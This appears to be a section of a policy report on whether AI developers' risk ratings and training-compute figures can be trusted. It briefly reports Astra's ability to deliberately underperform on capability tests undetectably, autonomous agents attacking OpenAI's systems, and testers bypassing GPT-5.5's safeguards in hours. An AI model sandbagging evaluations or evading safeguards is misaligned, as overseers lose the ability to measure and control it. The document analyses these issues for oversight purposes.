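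A simpler explanation for the public rating is that it was a fairly small burden on OpenAI. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning about it. The company decided when to confirm the level, which safeguards to add and whether they were sufficient. In the illustrative bank model, an owner with little to gain from a false report has little reason to make one, regardless of how much it relies on the figure.

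A high rating can also help sell a model, because a dangerous hacking tool is useful to defenders. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos model "incredible marketing". If the marketing value offsets the cost of safeguards, developers may rate their models honestly, but they could also exaggerate the danger.

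Exposure probably explains much of OpenAI's internal security work, while discretion explains more about how it applied its public rules. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this view. OpenAI argued that safeguards were unnecessary even though they would have protected the company itself from a misaligned model in internal use, so its own exposure had not been enough to make it interpret the rule cautiously. Five months later, agents running on other models attacked its systems. Johnston told Nolan that the attackers clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

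OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement, but this rating is no better a test of the company's honesty, because a High rating would have required only security controls that Astra's other ratings already made necessary. A Critical rating applies to a model that can fully automate AI research, and it again requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards. A developer in a close race would have much more to lose from a Critical rating than from a High one. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the rating, partly because one of the main tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's private research.

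### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind handled uncertainty

Other developers have also had to classify models on inconclusive evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer clearly rule this out. Part of its evidence was a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model's help produced better plans than those with only the internet.

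Google DeepMind faced a similar question about hacking the same year. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had solved enough hacking challenges to pass an early-warning threshold, but had not reached the level the threshold was meant to give warning of. The company sped up its work on safeguards and left the classification unchanged.

Anthropic treated uncertainty as sufficient reason to apply the stronger protections, while Google DeepMind treated it as a reason to prepare. Either approach can be honest, but two developers with equally capable models could announce different levels. An outsider comparing them would need to know how each developer treats doubtful cases as well as how the models scored.

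Developers can also reduce the burden a classification places on them by changing their commitments. According to Axios, in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued. That may be true, but the change also means that Anthropic has to do less when it accurately gives a model a high rating.

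OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

### A model that behaves differently under test

A developer can report its test results honestly and still be wrong because the model did worse in the test than it could have. In Volkswagen's case, by contrast, the company was responsible for the deception. If a model underperforms without its developer's knowledge, the developer relies on the same mistaken result that it publishes. The developer has a strong reason to find the problem, since its own safeguards depend on the result.

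OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, and that the company would probably be unable to detect this reliably if the model tried to hide it. Astra was told to underperform in those tests, so they are not evidence that it did so in the tests that determined its rating. A Critical rating is also less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance than a low one, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a real browser. Outside testers face the same difficulty in detecting underperformance, so adding more of them does not automatically solve the problem.

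### What outside testers can check

Outside testing protects better against misreporting by a developer, but how well depends on what the testers can see and publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found a general way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, Transformer reported. The public therefore had an independent measurement of the model's abilities but had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the final safeguards worked.

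The institute's checks on Astra were also incomplete. It examined whether the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but could not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent. Irregular's hacking tests were more directly relevant to the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts found successful attacks on hardened software, while Irregular found none on fully hardened targets. A second opinion is therefore useful even when both testers are honest, because either set of results alone would have given too simple a picture.

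OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation when the company considers it warranted and when it is available and feasible. OpenAI therefore decides whether outsiders evaluate its models, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors under the old rules. AI testers may be more independent than those auditors were, but a company that can choose its testers, set their deadlines and decide which model they see can considerably influence what they find.

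Broader access can reduce that influence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to examine whole companies periodically, not just models approaching release. Such a review is more likely to find a powerful research model that has no public classification. It also makes separation harder, because the evaluator can compare internal evidence with what the company publishes. But the developers approved which private facts METR could disclose, so they could still withhold awkward facts from the public.

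In November 2026 OpenAI invited METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocol in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Talking to employees could be especially useful for checking classifications, because a test score alone does not show whether staff argued for a higher level. The assessments are still a pilot, and OpenAI could end or narrow them if it disliked the results.

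### Carnegie's proposals

Governments could make outside checks less dependent on a developer's goodwill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies powers to verify their claims. It recommends that California build up organisations that can evaluate models and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says California must decide how detailed safety frameworks should be.

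A more detailed framework would address the weakness that the OpenAI disputes exposed most clearly. If the framework had stated whether a model classified as High needed misalignment safeguards regardless of its autonomy, OpenAI could not have settled the question while releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had listed the safeguards for Critical in advance, outsiders could have checked Astra against the list. But detailed rules can become outdated quickly, and a company that expects a regulator to enforce every sentence may promise less. Developers could keep much of the flexibility they need by publishing how they interpret a disputed rule before they know which model it will affect.

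Incident reports would let regulators compare a classification with what the model later did, much as researchers compared German banks' risk estimates with actual defaults. The comparison would be much rougher, because serious incidents are rare and a model can cause one through poor security even if its rating was right. Regulators would also learn little from a lack of incidents if the model's safeguards had worked. Reports would be most useful when an event contradicts the developer's stated reasons for the classification, for example if the developer said a model could not work independently and it then did so for days.

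An Illinois bill, HB 4705, would add a more direct check by verifying that developers comply with their own safety policies, according to Transformer. This could show whether a company ran the tests it described and applied the safeguards it promised, but not whether it had set the right thresholds. It would also require experts who do not depend on the developers for work, and they may be hard to keep. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

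## Reports of the computing power used to train AI models

A model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Measuring it seems to take less judgement than classifying the model's abilities. Legislators in Europe and the United States use it to decide which developers owe extra safeguards. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, says they favour it because it is "easy to count and hard to fake". That description is fair for chip time, which developers track closely because it is so expensive, but less so for the FLOP total used in law, because developers have little other use for it.

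### Two ways to estimate training compute

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the formula

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

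The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because the chips spend some time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation. Together they do about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second, so they need about 70 days to reach the same 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

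The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas. The one based on model size suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Counting every parameter would overstate the computing power used to train a model that uses only some of them for each token.

### The thresholds

The table shows how long the 16,000 chips would take to reach each legal threshold.

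| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 4 hours | Document the model and summarise its training data |
| EU, model with systemic risk | 10^25 | 18 days | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California and New York | 10^26 | 6 months | Publish safety information, with more duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |

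The computing power used to train the example model is almost four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only 38 percent of the American one. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's lowest threshold is only an indicator, and it applies to models that generate language, images or video. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the same figure in July 2026, after the EU amended its AI Act.

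EU developers should estimate the total computing power for training before the main training run begins. A developer that expects to pass 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. A developer that expects to stay below must keep monitoring its total. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent if the estimate is the developer's best judgement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

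Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises their models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

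California leaves more to the developer, which determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), does not include training compute among the things a developer must publish about a new model. In effect, the developer reports only whether it passed the threshold, and it can report that it did not by publishing nothing. If it had undercounted, its violation would be failing to publish the required safety documents, since it would never have given anyone a false number.

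### What counts toward the total

Both formulas are simple once the developer knows what to include. In the example below, a developer has trained a model close to the EU threshold. The amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| Work | Computing used | Treatment in the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.2 | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training to refine the model) | 0.9 | Count |
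| Generating training data that the developer used and kept private | 0.2 | Count |
| Generating data that it discarded when choosing the best | 1.8 | Count |
| Experiments that failed | 1.0 | Leave out |
| Safety tests | 0.3 | Leave out |
| Training a larger model for this one to imitate | 30 | Leave out |

The main run alone comes to 8.2. Later training brings the total to 9.1, and generating the data that the developer used brings it to 9.3, which is still below the threshold. But under the guidelines, the developer also has to count the computing used to generate data it threw away, so the correct total is 11.1 and it has to notify the Commission. If the developer had made the generated data public, it could have left out the computing used to produce it, and the total would have been 9.1.

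The last row concerns *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. Including the parent's training would raise the total to 41.1. The guidelines exclude it, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that a distilled model's total includes the computing used to train the original. The firm's reading has some basis, because the guidelines also treat a developer's later work on a model as part of that model. A developer that distils its own model might therefore have made a new version of the parent, with the parent's duties. Lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether the parent's training counts in that case.

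California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Its definition does not mention generated data or parent models. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If the developer instead uses the 4 × 10^25 to generate training data, the law does not clearly settle whether the total is 1.1 × 10^26 or 7 × 10^25.

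Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a model above 10^26, if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. The final law instead follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that legislators also changed the test for which developers count as large from one based on computing to one based on revenue. Auditors already check most large companies' revenue, so that figure is probably harder to misreport.

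The EU total also depends on which company does the work. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify this model would therefore have a developer's duties only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

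### Which figures the developer relies on

Engineers need accurate records of chip-hours and utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 16,000 chips cost $768,000 a day. Raising utilisation from 40 to 45 percent would shorten the 70-day run by almost eight days and save about $6 million. An engineer with a false utilisation figure could miss a fault that costs that much.

Developers also use FLOP to plan training runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes *scaling laws*, the predictable relationship between a model's performance and its computing power, data and parameters. A developer deciding how large a model to train needs an accurate estimate of the FLOP for the main run.

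The legal total is a different figure because it combines work by several teams, sometimes over many months. An engineer deciding whether to continue reinforcement learning for another week compares the cost of that week with the likely improvement. The computing already used does not affect the decision. The finance department may want to know what the whole project cost, but its total would include the failed experiments and safety tests that the EU leaves out.

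EU legislators relied on developers' operational needs when they wrote the AI Act's notification rule. They reasoned in the preamble that developers plan and allocate their computing in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. This is a good reason to think that developers can make an honest estimate, but it doesn't give them an incentive to report it.

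The developer's position resembles that of Volkswagen, whose engines needed accurate sensor readings but not an accurate emissions certificate. The developer's reliance on its chip records does help a regulator in one way, because it means accurate records exist. If the developer reports a false total, those records will contradict it, and there will be engineers who know what they contain.

### False counts, lawful readings and real responses

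Suppose a developer runs the 16,000 chips for 20 days at 40 percent utilisation, which comes to 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. If it reports 35 percent utilisation, the reported total falls to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. This is separation, because the engineers continue to work with 40 percent. The developer changes only the utilisation figure and reports the numbers of chips and days correctly.

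A regulator could make underreporting harder by asking for both estimates. If the model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 9.1 trillion tokens, the formula based on its size also gives 1.09 × 10^25. The developer would then have to understate the number of tokens as well, by about 1.1 trillion. The guidelines let developers choose either method, so they don't have to give the Commission both estimates.

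The 30 percent margin makes a small lie easier to excuse. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.5 × 10^24, which is within the margin. That would still be misreporting if the developer knew the better figure, but an investigator would need internal records to prove it. Misreporting is easiest to excuse when the true total is just above the threshold, which is where the earlier model predicts it.

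Choosing a favourable reading of an unclear rule is different, because the developer can disclose every number and still argue for a lower total, for example by counting a distilled model without the compute used to train its parent model. As with the disputed safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework, the remedy is a clearer rule rather than a more accurate count.

Developers can also make real changes that reduce the total. Pistillo and Villalobos collected rough estimates of how much training compute several techniques save:

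- Reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can reduce the computing needed by up to about ten times.
- Expanding a smaller model into a larger one can save 20 to 76 percent.
- Letting the finished model do 100 to 1,000 times more computing when it answers can replace about 99 percent of the training compute, within certain limits.

Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings. If the first estimate is right, a developer could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch. The new model would fall below the EU threshold even if the developer counted its compute accurately. The developer might also have used these techniques simply to save money on training.

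These savings are a problem for the regulator, which uses training compute mainly as a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk. The company may also have duties for the larger parent model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers models that a company uses only internally if they are essential to a product or service it provides to others. Andrš (2026) similarly warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model they never release is outside the Act.

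The Commission can also change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, the 3.8 × 10^25 model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though its count would stay the same.

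### Rented chips and owned data centres

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's invoices are a second record of the computing it used. At $2 per chip-hour, the invoices for the 70-day run would show about 27 million chip-hours and $53 million. As with an electricity meter, the provider and the developer have opposing interests in the number of hours, which helps keep it accurate.

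The invoice also gives an upper limit that does not depend on what the developer reports. At 100 percent utilisation, those chip-hours could produce at most 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold. But many AI chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, and the EU guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer trained the model with less precise numbers, the limit would roughly double.

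Invoices are less useful for proving that a developer *has* passed a threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would need about 7 million of the 27 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 operations. The developer could claim that it used most of the hours for failed experiments or for answering customers' questions, and the provider may not know whether that is true. The developer could also split the run between two providers, so that neither invoice covered all of it. A provider that has invested in the developer may not want to expose a low count, just as a café customer who shares the tax saving may not want to expose the café.

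A developer that owns its data centres has no invoice for each hour of chip time. Its purchase records show how many chips it has, but they are little help in checking how much computing power it used to train any one model. Suppose it owns 100,000 of the chips in the example. At 40 percent utilisation, they could do about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year and would reach the EU threshold in under three days. A training run just large enough to trigger the EU's duties would use less than 1 percent of the year's capacity, so it could easily go unnoticed among the company's other work.

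Large training runs are often easier to see than this suggests. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that these runs depend on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and a small number of chip suppliers. But the infrastructure shows only what a company could train, so Belfield proposes that auditors receive continuing reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. An auditor could also send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors could then compare the reports with what they found on site.

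### Estimates from outside

An outsider can estimate training compute without the developer's help, although errors in the inputs multiply. Electricity use is one starting point. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 16,000 chips draw about 22 megawatts. An energy balance of the kind used to detect electricity theft could reveal that much demand, but not whether the chips were training one model, training several or serving customers.

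The table shows how ordinary uncertainty affects the total in the 3.8 × 10^25 example. The ranges are invented, but an outsider could easily be this unsure.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days of training | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^25 |

The highest total is five times the lowest, yet the whole range is above the EU threshold and below the American one. A rough estimate is therefore enough to show which side of a threshold a model is on when the model is far from it. If the best guess were 1.1 × 10^25, the same errors would give a range from about 0.4 to 2.2 × 10^25, and the estimate could not show whether the developer had to notify the Commission. It certainly could not reveal that a developer had understated its total by 12 percent.

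Published details narrow the range of plausible figures. Anyone who can download a model can count its parameters exactly, but they have to trust the developer about how many tokens it was trained on. A model's performance is also a clue, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, though distillation makes this clue less reliable.

Outsiders have sometimes disagreed by far more than these ranges. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. The second claim is wrong. The threshold is less than three times the size of a 3.8 × 10^25 run, and Belfield put GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Rijo, writing in October 2026, says that some models are above 10^26, though far fewer than are above 10^25.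 Epoch AI, a research group, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 by June 2025.

### No documented case of misreporting

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a developer misreporting its training compute to a regulator. This is only weak evidence of honesty, because the Commission has had the power to fine developers for just four months, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The largest developers may also have had little reason to lie, because their best models are too far above the 10^25 threshold for a small undercount to bring them below it.

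If developers were misreporting, the most likely sign would be an unusual number of totals just below a threshold. Notifications to regulators wouldn't reveal this, because developers below the threshold don't have to send them. The AI Office could look for it by requesting the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, which cover computing and energy use. But developers of some freely available models are exempt from keeping these documents unless the model poses a systemic risk. By falsely claiming a total below 10^25, such a developer could also avoid keeping the records that would help expose the false claim.

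Even a cluster of low totals would not prove misreporting, since some developers may have stopped training early to avoid the extra duties. To tell the difference, investigators would need chip logs, invoices or someone who had worked on the model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may be especially useful here because the engineers who ran the training know the true utilisation.

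By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.
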